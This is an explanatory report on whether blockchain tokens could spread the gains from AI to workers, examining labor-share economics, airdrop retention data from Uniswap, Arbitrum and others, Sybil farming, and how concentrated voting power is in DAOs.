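# Can Tokenized Network Ownership Spread the Gains from AI to Ordinary People?

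## The claim that tokens could replace lost wages, and how to test it

Tokenized network ownership gives the users of a digital network tradable units, called tokens, that are supposed to carry a vote, an income or a share of the network's value. The idea comes from the blockchain industry, where some people now offer it as an answer to the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will move income from people who work to people who own things. They argue that workers who lose wages this way could make up the loss with income from tokens in the networks they already use.

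### Blockchains, tokens and airdrops

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in common, so that no one of them can change it alone. Small programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, carry out rules automatically: they can split a payment among a thousand holders, say, or lock a sum until a certain date. An op-ed of December 2024, a16z crypto's *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, presents this as a way to make binding promises about property and payouts, since no single company keeps the record. (a16z crypto is the arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that invests in blockchain companies and tokens.)

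A token is a transferable unit on such a record, unrelated to the fragments of text that language models process. Each token is held at an address, which is an account. One person can open many addresses, and one exchange can keep the tokens of a million customers at a single address, so the number of addresses does not show how many people own tokens. A governance token gives its holder a vote on a network's rules or on how it spends its money. Each token usually carries one vote, so voting power depends on wealth. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body that governs itself through such votes and keeps its treasury in smart contracts.

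Networks often send free tokens to the addresses of past users, which is called an airdrop. Founders, employees and investors usually receive locked tokens that unlock gradually, which is called vesting. Someone with 1,000 tokens that vest evenly over four years can sell 250 after the first year.

### Who makes the argument

Chris Dixon (2024) argues in *Top crypto investor Chris Dixon on 'the computer versus the casino'*, an excerpt from the book *Read Write Own*, that tokens could spread ownership more widely than company shares have. Business partnerships before the mid-nineteenth century had tens of owners. Limited liability, which capped what a shareholder could lose, raised the number to millions. Blockchain networks that hand out tokens through airdrops, grants and rewards for contributors could one day have billions. The book's title refers to three stages of the internet, in which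 people could first only read, then could also write and publish, and will, Dixon argues, use tokens to own part of the services they use. Dixon leads a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain projects with the aim of selling its stakes at a profit.

Dixon acknowledges the speculation and separates people who want to build networks (the "computer") from people who want to gamble (the "casino"). But Dixon also insists that tokens must stay tradable, arguing that people don't own what they cannot sell. This strains the argument, because the right to sell is also how a few people end up holding tokens that were widely distributed at first. As a compromise, Dixon suggests banning resale for some years or until a network reaches certain milestones, which is similar to vesting and would postpone the sales.

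In 2026 *The AI ownership rush*, by Dixon's colleague Robert Hackett, extended the framework to AI. Hackett is an editor at a16z crypto and edited Dixon's book, and the firm states in its standard disclaimer that it holds publicly traded digital assets. He describes AI as the high point of the reading and writing eras and takes the current scramble for stakes in AI companies as a sign that the owning era has begun. Investors do pour money into special-purpose vehicles (companies that exist only to hold a block of someone else's shares), buy startup shares second-hand, and trade futures on firms that have not yet gone public. But nearly all of these investments are claims, or imitations of claims, on company shares. We can learn little from investors' strong demand for equity in AI firms about whether a token in some other network would pay anyone an income, and less about people with no money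 to invest.

Adam Winnick (2025) argues in *AI is gobbling our personal data* that AI companies train on and profit from what users type, and that blockchains could turn those users into "economic stakeholders" in the services that use their data. Winnick founded Finality Capital Partners, a venture fund for digital assets.

### From wages to capital

These arguments concern users, investors and data. The version about wages needs a further premise, from economics.

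A household's income is its wages plus the return on what it owns. A household with $60,000 in wages and $20,000 in savings at 5 percent takes in $61,000. If AI cut those wages by a tenth, the household would need another $120,000 of assets at the same return to make up the loss. A country's income divides the same way, into the labor share (pay and benefits) and the capital share (profits, rent and interest).

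What machines do to this division depends on how easily they stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ: the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. In the standard textbook model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labor income = A × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K/L is capital per worker and A is a constant. Suppose labor starts with 60 percent of income and capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 0.5, the labor share *rises* to about 86 percent. If σ is 2, it falls to about 43 percent. The dividing line is σ = 1.

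In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain the first case with hammers. A third hammer adds little when people have only two hands, so as hammers accumulate, their owners earn less on each one and the hands become more valuable. Trammell and Patel accept the usual view that this has held for centuries, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital in the US economy a poor substitute for labor. But they argue that with sufficiently advanced AI and robots, labor would stop limiting what capital can produce. Capital could then accumulate without losing its value, its share of income would approach 100 percent, and without strong redistribution nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start, or their heirs.

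Labor's share of income can fall while pay rises, but the token argument tends to conflate a falling share with falling pay. In the σ = 2 example above, output almost doubles, so the wage rises by 40 percent while labor's share drops from 60 to 43 percent. Trammell and Patel themselves say that wages could be very high in absolute terms even under full automation. Whether workers lose pay or only receive a smaller share of a larger total depends on how AI arrives.

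The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60 or 70 percent, but denies that the share must therefore reach 100. That would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or that the return on capital stay above what savers demand forever, however much capital accumulates. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's chips obsolete and investors have to earn that loss back. This argument weakens the essay's endpoint of a 100 percent capital share more than it weakens the token claim, which requires only a substantial fall in labor's share. Albrecht's point about obsolescence still applies to tokens, because a stake in AI hardware or software quickly becomes obsolete, and part of its income must go on replacing it.

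The economist Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, raised a different doubt in a June 2026 interview with Patel. He argued that people value some goods because a person made or delivered them. In one of his experiments, participants paid much more for an art print by a human than for one by AI, but the premium for the human print shrank when they learned that 500 copies existed. If that preference is strong and widespread, spending moves to human services as automated goods become cheap, and labor's share of income may hold up. Trammell, in the same conversation, thought it more likely that people would keep spending the money on new automated products, but granted that either outcome was possible. Imas said the data to settle the question do not exist.

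The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows if one also assumes that humans remain the main owners of capital and that the law keeps respecting property at any scale. He thinks neither is safe to assume in a world where machines outperform people at everything. This objection is stronger for tokens than for land or shares, because a token often has no court or statute behind it.

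### What has happened to labor income so far

American workers received 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest labor share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. For businesses outside farming, the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to Matt Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It had mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. A second official series, which is lower because it divides pay and benefits by the income of the entire economy, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

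AI's part in this decline is disputed, and the timing suggests it has been small so far. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Eva Roytburg, 2026) cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, who thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI. In the first series, the latest reading is one to four points below the range of the 2010s, and AI could account for at most about that much. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists also blame workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how firms record business income. Imas told Patel that one researcher finds no long-run fall when accounting rules are held constant,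 and that you "have to squint" to see an effect of AI in the employment data.

In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) raises the possibility that AI will help lower- and middle-income workers most. None of this refutes the token claim, which concerns what to do *if* AI takes a large part of labor income. But if weak bargaining power is behind the fall in labor's share of income, higher pay would be a more direct remedy than tokens.

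### Who owns the capital now

If income does move to capital, the gains will go to the people who already own it. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of public stocks, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. Of an extra $100 in dividends, the bottom half would therefore get $1. The average household in the top 1 percent would get about 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half.

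This is awkward for Dixon's historical parallel. Limited liability did create millions of shareholders, and two centuries later one household in a hundred owns most of the stock. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned none. What poorer households do own is largely their homes, and Trammell and Patel see little reason for an automated economy to want an ordinary house more than people do today. Young AI companies are harder still to reach, because many stay private for years. Private firms' part of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. (Hackett wrote as several very large AI companies were preparing to list, which would open some of them to anyone with a brokerage account.)

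In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board writing in a personal capacity, models this gap. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI. In the baseline, the leap raises total consumption by half and cuts the typical household's share of it in half, leaving the household with 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it consumed before. The household can protect itself in part by buying listed AI stocks, which pay more after the leap, but it cannot buy founders' stakes, shares in private firms, or shares in firms that do not exist yet. Demand for protection also makes AI stocks expensive. At a 1 percent yearly chance of the leap, with no risk of human extinction, they trade at 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 for other stocks. If households could also buy the equity that is closed to them, they could insure themselves almost completely.

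An AI system wrote the whole paper except the preface and most of an appendix. Chen says in the preface that the third proposition is wrong as stated, but the results here do not depend on it.

Tokens seem to supply the market missing from Chen's model, a way for ordinary people to hold AI capital that they can't buy on the stock exchange. An airdrop would also reach people who can't afford stocks, whom the model leaves out because its one representative household can. Chen, however, proposes taxation. In a more extreme version of the AI leap, output grows tenfold while household consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before the leap, even with over a quarter of the proceeds lost to waste. Trammell and Patel also mainly favor taxing capital, though they want rules that let small investors pool their money to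 get the returns large ones get.

Imas thinks ownership has an advantage over government checks, which last only as long as the people in power want them to. But Patel and Imas agreed that it is hard to choose what people should own, because today's leading AI company may be worth nothing in ten years and a robotics firm nobody has heard of may take its place. Tokens make this problem worse because each one is a bet on a single network.

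### Measuring how concentrated a network is

People often use two numbers to describe how concentrated a token's ownership is. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one holder has everything. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together control more than half of the tokens.

Take an invented network with 1,000 tokens and ten holders, who have 400, 200, 120, 80, 60, 50, 40, 25, 15 and 10. The largest holder alone has 40 percent and the two largest have 60, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. For the Gini coefficient, line the holders up from smallest to largest, multiply each holding by its place in the line, and add up: 1 × 10 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 25 and so on to 10 × 400, which comes to 8,205. With n holders and T tokens the formula is

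G = 2 × sum ÷ (n × T) − (n + 1) ÷ n

or 16,410 ÷ 10,000 − 1.1 = 0.54. For comparison, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for public stocks.

Both numbers depend heavily on what one counts, and a blockchain shows addresses, not people.

| What one counts | Gini | Nakamoto |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people with 100 tokens each | 0 | 6 |
| The ten holders above, one address each | 0.54 | 2 |
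| The same, but the largest holder spreads 400 tokens over 40 addresses | 0.47 | 5 |
| The same ten, but the eight smallest keep their tokens at one exchange address | 0.13 | 2 |
| The same ten, plus ninety people who hold nothing | 0.95 | 2 |

In the third and fourth rows, the network looks more equal although nobody's wealth has changed. The last row matters most for the question of wages, because people who never received a token do not appear on the blockchain, so a figure for token holders leaves them out.

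### Five tests

Between the profit of an AI system and the bank account of somebody who lost work to it there are five links.

The first test is *income*: the network has to earn money from AI customers who pay it for computing power, data or models. A token's price can rise for a long time without such customers, but then earlier buyers' gains come from later buyers, not from AI. Even a useful network may fail this test. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from a new technology has tended to go to the owners of things that complement it, as when railways enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who laid track.

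Next, token holders must have a claim to the money under a law, a contract or a smart contract. Voting rights alone don't entitle them to payments, and a company that runs a successful network can book all the network's revenue as its own and owe them nothing.

The *reach* test is whether people outside the industry get the tokens. An airdrop to past users of a trading platform goes to people who were already trading. World makes the most direct attempt to pass the test by offering a token grant to everyone it can verify as human.

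Then people have to keep the tokens they receive, which is *retention*. Someone who receives $500 in tokens and sells them the same week has received a one-time gift, which may be welcome but won't help with next year's rent. People who are short of money have good reason to sell, and Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to widen by itself, since the rich save more and earn higher returns.

The last test is *control*, or whether small holders can protect the payout. In the invented network above, the two largest holders could vote to create 1,000 new tokens and keep them all. The other eight would still have their 400 tokens, but their share would fall from 40 percent to 20 percent.

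Because the links follow one another, their effects multiply. Suppose a network earns $100 million from AI in a year and owes half of it to token holders. People outside the industry received a fifth of the tokens, so they would be due $10 million, but they have since sold three quarters of those tokens, which leaves $2.5 million. The large holders then vote to keep four fifths of every payout in the treasury, which leaves $500,000. Split among a million people, that is 50 cents each. If the share passed on at any step were zero, they would receive nothing.

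A cooperative or a state fund like Alaska's or Norway's has to get through the same five links, though by other means. Whether the payments could replace a wage also depends on how much profit there is and how many people share it.

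## Airdrops from Uniswap to Arbitrum: who kept the free tokens

An airdrop is the simplest way for a network to give tokens to its users, and because blockchains are public, anyone can look up what the users then did with them. The best-documented airdrops come from crypto exchanges and similar services, not from networks that sell AI, so they are relevant to the tests of reach and retention but have little to do with the income test.

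### From snapshot to claim

A network that plans an airdrop picks a date and makes a list, called a snapshot, of every address that had used it by then. It uses a formula to turn each address's past activity into a number of tokens, and loads those tokens into a smart contract. The owner of a listed address connects a wallet (the software that controls an address) to the network's website and approves a transaction, and the contract sends the tokens. Networks often take the snapshot before they announce anything, so that newcomers can't rush in to qualify.

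Uniswap, an exchange where people swap tokens through smart contracts instead of a broker, ran the airdrop that others copied. According to Uniswap Labs' *Introducing UNI* (2020), each of the 251,534 addresses that had used the exchange before September 1 of that year could claim 400 units of a new token, UNI. These included about 12,000 addresses whose transactions had all failed. People who had supplied the exchange with tokens to trade against shared another 49 million UNI, and 220 owners of a token redeemable for a pair of socks got 1,000 each.

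Uniswap described its aim as "shared community ownership". Past users received 15 percent of the billion UNI created. The team, investors and advisers received 40 percent, vesting over four years, and most of the rest went to a treasury that token holders control by vote. A grant of 400 UNI was 0.00004 percent of the total.

The grant of 400 UNI tokens was worth about $1,200 when it arrived, and The Defiant's *Uniswap's UNI Instantly Becomes One of DeFi's Most Widely Held Tokens* compared it to a stimulus check or a universal basic income. Daodu's *Can Uniswap (UNI) Get Back to $10 After a 21% Monthly Drop?* (2026) puts the October 22, 2026 price of $7.11 at 84.2 percent below the 2021 record, which implies that the grant was worth about $18,000 at its peak. By December 5 the price had fallen by almost half, to $3.78, according to EconoTimes' *Uniswap (UNI) Rebounds 6.41% in One Hour to $3.78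 on Binance* (2026). At that price the 400 tokens were worth $1,512, about a quarter more than when they arrived, before inflation.

### How many recipients sold

Very few people held that long. In *The Uniswap Airdrop*, Alsie L. (2022) used data from the analytics site Dune and counted over 75 percent of recipient wallets as sellers within seven days, 85 percent within 90 days and 93 percent after two years. Most sold while UNI traded at between $2 and $4. The count treats an emptied wallet as a sale, so it includes some people who only moved their tokens to another wallet they owned.

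Of the wallets that bought UNI after the airdrop, 26 percent still held some, compared with about 7 percent of the wallets that received it free. Fan, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Altruistic and Profit-oriented*, found a similar pattern at ParaSwap, another exchange, where addresses that had also bought the token tended to hold larger balances than addresses that had only received it free.

The broadest study is *Airdrops* by Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023, revised September 2025). They collected the transfer records of nine airdropped tokens up to October 2024 (for Arbitrum and Optimism, up to the spring of that year). To recognize sales, they needed to know which addresses belong to exchanges. They gathered public labels from websites that display blockchain records, and checked the addresses that received tokens from the most senders, since exchanges collect deposits from thousands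 of customers. They found 3,569 exchange addresses, of which 3,011 belong to companies such as Binance and 558 to decentralized exchanges such as Uniswap. They measured what share of the airdropped tokens recipients sent to one of these addresses in their first transfer.

| Airdrop | What the project does | Recipient addresses | Tokens sold in the first transfer | Recipients who sent tokens to an exchange |
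|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | Pools customers' tokens to earn staking rewards | 516 | 65.75% | 77% |
| 1inch | Token exchange | 43,806 | 58.67% | 60% |
| Optimism | Cheaper transactions for the Ethereum blockchain | 160,603 | 48.21% | 61% |
| ENS | Readable names for addresses | 102,824 | 46.74% | 52% |
| Uniswap | Token exchange | 221,087 | 43.69% | 54% |
| Tornado Cash | Hides where payments come from | 5,474 | 33.71% | 54% |
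| Arbitrum | Cheaper transactions for Ethereum | 583,137 | 28.64% | 40% |
| Arkham | Blockchain analytics | 64,724 | 19.79% | 16% |
| dYdX | Exchange for derivatives | 72,870 | 13.56% | 22% |

Messias and colleagues conclude that recipients sold most of the tokens almost at once. Their data support this for two of the nine airdrops, and the higher of those two figures, Lido's 65.75 percent, is the least reliable. It rests on 516 recorded claims, and a single address received almost 19 percent of the tokens, so one owner's decision could have moved the result by that much. One address also received nearly 12 percent of the tokens in 1inch's airdrop.

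Across all nine airdrops combined, about 45 percent of the 1.26 million recipient addresses sent tokens to an exchange at some point. Among those that did, the median delay was under three hours at Uniswap and about five days at Arbitrum.

The share of Uniswap recipients who gave up at least part of their stake is 54 percent by the exchange method and 93 percent by Dune's count. Dune's count is too high for the reason given above. The exchange method misses some sales because it covers only exchanges that someone has labeled, but it also counts people who deposit tokens at an exchange and leave them there unsold. The true share probably lies between the two, which would still be more than half of recipients.

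Later airdrops have not done much better. Monad, a new blockchain, gave tokens to 76,021 wallets when it launched in November 2025. Five days later, 58.8 percent of them had sold everything and 31.1 percent had sold nothing, according to Armani (2025), in *Dune Digest 037*. That is a somewhat better first week than Uniswap's, but recipients tend to keep selling after the first week. BeInCrypto's *Delphi Says Airdrops Are Over as 94% of Wallets Dump* reports that Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, found 4 to 11 percentage points more sellers after 90 days than after 30 in a study of UNI, Arbitrum's token and several others. The 94 percent in the headline is the worst case, as is the 80 percent that the crypto firm Arrakis reported for first-day selling in 2025 launches, according to The Defiant.

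A rising token price does little for recipients who sell early, as happened with the trading platform Hyperliquid. Otomato (2026), a crypto firm writing on its own blog, followed all 94,019 wallets that received Hyperliquid's token. The median recipient sold at $6.25, and by July 2026 the token was at $67, almost eleven times that price.

### Whether the users stayed

Networks usually give away tokens to win customers. A recipient can sell the tokens and remain a customer, or keep them and never use the network again, so token retention and user retention have to be measured separately. Even researchers mix them up. Two papers, both co-written by Yaish and Livshits, cite the ParaSwap study for a figure of 61 percent. Messias and colleagues give it as the share of tokens that recipients sold, while Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish (2024), in *Platform Building with Fake Users*, give it as the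 share of recipients who stopped using the exchange.

Most Uniswap recipients also stopped using the exchange. Over 62,000 of them traded each week in mid-September 2020, about 10,000 a year later and 4,000 by September 2022, according to Alsie L. The few who remained traded heavily, and for much of that time recipients made up less than a tenth of traders but 15 to 40 percent of volume.

Messias and colleagues look most closely at Arbitrum, which gave its users tokens worth roughly $1.6 billion in March 2023. The median address received 1,250 tokens, worth about $1,700 at the launch-day price. They compared Arbitrum's activity over the rest of the period with its average in the 50 days before the airdrop and with activity on rival networks over the same months. Active addresses rose by half and stayed there, but transactions per address fell to less than 75 percent of their earlier level,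 so total transactions grew by at most an eighth (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125).

Many occasional newcomers would also lower the average, so its fall doesn't prove that the old users lost interest. Arbitrum's shrinking lead over its rival Optimism is better evidence. Arbitrum collected 1.96 times as much in daily fees as Optimism before the airdrop and 1.74 times as much by the end of the period. However, the value of assets held on Arbitrum rose by more than 50 percent and did not fall much afterward.

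Messias and colleagues also point out that ZKsync Era, another competitor, overtook Arbitrum's address count within two months without any airdrop. This is weak evidence, because many people were using ZKsync in the hope of an airdrop. The authors did part of the work while at Matter Labs, the company that develops ZKsync, but they have published their data and code, so others can check the results.

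Some evidence is more favorable to airdrops. A report by the analytics firm DappRadar, covered by The Defiant in September 2025, found that activity after an airdrop falls back within weeks but settles 20 to 40 percent above where it began. Yang et al. (2025), in *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, studied Farcaster, a social network with several kinds of token reward. They matched people who received rewards with similar people who didn't, compared how their activity changed from the four weeks before the first reward to the four weeks after, and found that rewards raised most kinds of activity. But four weeks is a short time, and posting more often on a social network doesn't make anyone an owner of it.

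### One person with twenty thousand addresses

These figures count addresses, and some people control many. Posing as many users to collect many rewards is called a Sybil attack, or airdrop farming in this setting. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, traced farmers in the records of two networks, Hop and LayerZero. Farmers typically fund a set of wallets together, run them through the same qualifying transactions, and gather the proceeds at the end.

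In July 2023 one farmer tried to make more than 20,000 accounts on ZKsync Era look like busy customers before ZKsync gave out its own tokens. According to Messias and colleagues, the farmer created a worthless token called Gemstone, announced an airdrop of it to the farmer's own accounts, and built an exchange with secret code where those accounts could trade it. Within about a week the farmer had distributed 99.5 percent of the Gemstone supply, and nearly all of it then flowed back to a single address. On the terms Uniswap offered in 2020, 20,000 accounts would have collected $24 million.

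*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) puts the share of Sybil addresses above 30 percent in some well-known airdrops. For Arbitrum, Halaburda and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the recipient addresses shared an owner with another one, and that almost 22 percent belonged to groups of 20 or more. Airdrops therefore reach fewer people than the number of addresses suggests, and it is harder to tell how many people kept their tokens. About 40 percent of Arbitrum's recipient addresses sent tokens to an exchange. Among addresses outside the large groups, the share could range from under a quarter, if every address in those groups sent tokens to an exchange, to about half, if none did because farmers gathered their tokens at one address first.

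Networks try to keep farmers out with surprise snapshots, software that looks for suspicious patterns, and services that score how likely an account is to be human. LayerZero offered 15 percent of their tokens to farmers who admitted to farming. Each defense works for a while, but farmers now use new networks long before any announcement in case there is an airdrop. They can also use one set of faked credentials for several airdrops.

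### Airdrops as payment for work

Halaburda and colleagues argue that keeping farmers out can be a mistake. An exchange needs people to deposit tokens that others can trade against, and it may not care who they are. Suppose a farmer can set up one qualifying deposit for $2. If the exchange pays $1.90 per deposit, no farmer comes. If it pays $2.10, farmers create deposits without limit. But if it sets aside a fixed pool of $1 million and divides it equally, farmers keep arriving until each claim is worth exactly what it cost:

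number of claims = pool ÷ cost per claim = 1,000,000 ÷ 2 = 500,000

Ordinary users don't claim, because making a deposit is more trouble to them than the $2 is worth. They still gain, because they trade on a better exchange. In one of the paper's examples, a unit of activity costs 0.20 to buy from farmers and 0.80 from ordinary users. If the network screens out every farmer, no activity is worth buying and it attracts 60 percent of its potential users, compared with all of them if it lets farmers in.

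Some of this value can outlast the people who supplied it. Write A for the activity the network buys, ρ for the part that survives into the next period, β for how much the network values later revenue relative to present revenue, R′ for the extra revenue from one more unit of activity, and c for its cost. The network should buy until

R′(A) + βρ × R′(ρA) = c

Reviews, listings and software built on top of a network stay behind when their makers leave, so their ρ is high. Deposits that a farmer withdraws the next week have a ρ near zero. When more survives, more airdrops are worth their cost. The lasting rise in the assets held on Arbitrum would be consistent with this, though Halaburda and colleagues do not estimate how many real airdrops meet their conditions. If a network rewards people only for logging in or trading back and forth, the reward is just a discount and farmers are a pure loss.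 The model also takes the token's price as given.

This result is encouraging for the network but bad for anyone who hopes airdrops will spread ownership. The tokens go to farmers, who only break even, while ordinary users get a better service but no stake. Halaburda and colleagues find that ordinary users can receive tokens if a person's first claim costs less than a farmer's fake one. In that case, a small pool goes entirely to real users, but a larger pool draws in farmers.

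The cost of faking a person limits how much an expected airdrop can pay. Once a claim is worth more than that cost, people create fake identities to collect extra claims, which dilutes everyone's share. Uniswap could give $1,200 to each address because hardly anyone expected it. A program meant to replace wages would have to pay much more, every year, to people who knew about it in advance. World scans irises to try to make faking a person expensive enough for such a program to work.

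### What a sold token is worth

Recipients who sold their tokens still got money from the airdrop. Alsie L. sees nothing wrong with selling, since people may need the money or have better uses for it. Arrakis goes further and calls immediate selling rational, because recipients paid nothing for the tokens and expect the price to fall. DappRadar found that about 88 percent of airdropped tokens lose value within three months, so that expectation is usually correct.

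The reply is even stronger for a token like UNI. According to EconoTimes' *Uniswap Technical Readings Do Not Confirm a UNI Price Reversal* (2026), its holders can vote on fees and on the treasury but have no individual claim on the exchange's revenue. Someone who holds UNI for six years collects no income from it, while someone who sold in the first week and bought shares in an index fund has received dividends ever since. What matters is therefore whether people keep some capital, even if it isn't UNI, and blockchain records can't show what recipients did with the dollars they got from selling.

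The Uniswap airdrop was too small to replace lost wages for long. The household in the earlier example needed $120,000 of assets at 5 percent to replace $6,000 a year. At the launch price, the airdrop was worth $1,200, or about ten weeks of the missing pay. Invested at the same rate, it would bring in $60 a year, 1 percent of what the household lost. Even a recipient who sold at the peak and invested the whole $18,000 would get $900 a year.

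The sellers' money came from other people who bought the tokens, not from the exchange's customers. By late 2022 more than 825,000 wallets that got no airdrop had held UNI at some point, and new buyers arrived fastest in May 2021, when the price was near its record. UNI bought at that record had lost 92 percent of its value by December 2026. Most of the recipients' windfall was therefore a transfer from later buyers, many of them presumably no richer than the recipients. Selling also shifts the votes attached to a token toward large holders.

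Messias and colleagues suggest two remedies. Networks could replace tokens with discounts on future fees, which are worthless to anyone who leaves. Discounts might well keep users but would give them nothing to own. The second remedy, which Messias and colleagues leave for others to test, is to lock the tokens for a time, much as Dixon proposes. A lock would have stopped Hyperliquid's median recipient from selling at $6.25. It would also have forced the recipients of most other airdrops to hold their tokens while the price fell.

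## Voting in Uniswap, Compound, ENS and other DAOs: who decides

People who keep their airdropped tokens can also vote, which is supposed to let them stop anyone from taking the network's money. The blockchain records these votes too, so researchers can count who casts them.

### One proposal from start to finish

In November 2025 Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the exchange, and the Uniswap Foundation proposed UNIfication, a plan to use part of the exchange's trading fees to destroy UNI (Roy 2025, *Uniswap community passes UNIfication proposal, 100M UNI set to be burnt*).

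A Uniswap proposal usually begins on a public forum. It then goes to a trial vote, the "temperature check", on Snapshot, a website where voting is free because the votes are not blockchain transactions. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) warn in *Slaying the Dragon* that a DAO can ignore the result of an off-chain vote like this. The binding vote takes place on the blockchain, where every voter pays a transaction fee. To start one, a person usually needs a minimum number of votes, called the proposal threshold, so most small holders can't do it on their own.

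UNI holders can't vote until they delegate, which means assigning their votes, but not their tokens, to an address that will cast them. People who want to vote themselves delegate to their own address. Each address must give all its votes to one delegate, who can't pass them on. Many people miss the delegation step. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) found that on an average day almost 30 percent of the votes at ENS, the naming service, came from accounts with no voting power.

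A proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and reaches a quorum, which at Uniswap is 40 million UNI. The UNIfication proposal got 125,342,017 votes for and 742 against on December 25, 2025, according to Coinspeaker's *Uniswap Approves 100M UNI Burn, Activates Fee Switch* (2025). Those votes represented about an eighth of the billion UNI that Uniswap created. Smart contracts carry out a decision after a timelock, a waiting period of about two days that gives people who dislike the result time to withdraw their money.

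Of Uniswap's 87 on-chain proposals up to June 2025, 59 were carried out, 24 were canceled and only four ended any other way, according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025). Almost every proposal that reaches a final vote passes, which suggests that the people who write the proposals and take part in the trial votes have more say than the final count shows.

### How few tokens it takes

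Most holders never vote. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) studied Uniswap and Compound, a lending service, and found that holders voted with less than 15 percent of the tokens in circulation on average, so 7.5 percent was enough to win. Shareholders of US companies vote about 70 percent of shares at shareholder meetings.

Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, give an example in which half the tokens don't vote and the ordinary voters favor a proposal two to one. Large holders with just 12.6 percent of all tokens can then defeat it. More generally, let t be the share of all tokens that vote, including the large holders' own, and y the share of the ordinary votes that are in favor. Large holders who vote against the proposal win if their share w of all tokens satisfies

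w > t × (2y − 1) ÷ (2y)

With t = 0.5 and y = 2/3, the right-hand side is 12.5 percent. It rises to almost 19 percent at a turnout of 75 percent, which is normal for a listed company. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found an average turnout of 6.3 percent across 216 DAOs, and at that turnout the right-hand side is 1.6 percent. A quorum limits this only a little. Uniswap's quorum is 4 percent of all UNI, so a holder with 4 percent could pass a proposal alone if nobody opposed it.

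Some people have tried to use DAO votes to enrich themselves. In April 2022 an attacker took over Beanstalk, which issues a coin meant to hold a steady value. The attacker used a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, to get enough voting power to pass two proposals that drained about $181 million from the treasury. In July 2024 a large holder known as Humpy won a vote at Compound to put $24 million of its token, COMP, into a protocol that Humpy controlled. Bena (2025), in a *Discussion* of the paper by Cong and colleagues, describes an attacker who gathered 33 percent of a DAO's voting power and proposed code that would create 11.8 billion new tokens for the attacker.

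### What researchers measured

*Decentralization illusion in Decentralized Finance* (Sun, Stasinakis and Sermpinis, 2022) is an early study of MakerDAO's polls from August 2019 to October 2021. MakerDAO, which runs a dollar-linked coin, gained users quickly, but a small group cast most of the votes.

Three later teams measured Compound, Uniswap and ENS, so their results can be compared. Fritsch and colleagues' results are for March 1, 2022, Feichtinger and colleagues' for January 31, 2023, and Messias and Ide's for June 19, 2025. The table gives the Gini coefficient among token holders and the Nakamoto coefficient among delegates, which is the smallest number of delegates who together make a majority.

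| | March 2022 | January 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound: holder Gini | 0.998 | 0.996 | above 0.99 |
| Uniswap: holder Gini | 0.996 | 0.992 | above 0.99 |
| ENS: holder Gini | 0.977 | 0.914 | above 0.99 |
| Compound: delegates with a majority | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Uniswap: delegates with a majority | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS: delegates with a majority | 18 | 19 | 1 |

ENS, Uniswap and Compound are among the less concentrated DAOs. In 17 of the 21 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the voting power, and in 12 of them three or fewer did. Messias and Ide also included Aave, a lending service like Compound, and Nouns, which auctions digital art. The Gini coefficient of voting power was above 0.94 in all five, compared with 0.7 to 0.85 for wealth in most countries. It was that high even at Nouns, where the tokens themselves were spread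 more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75.

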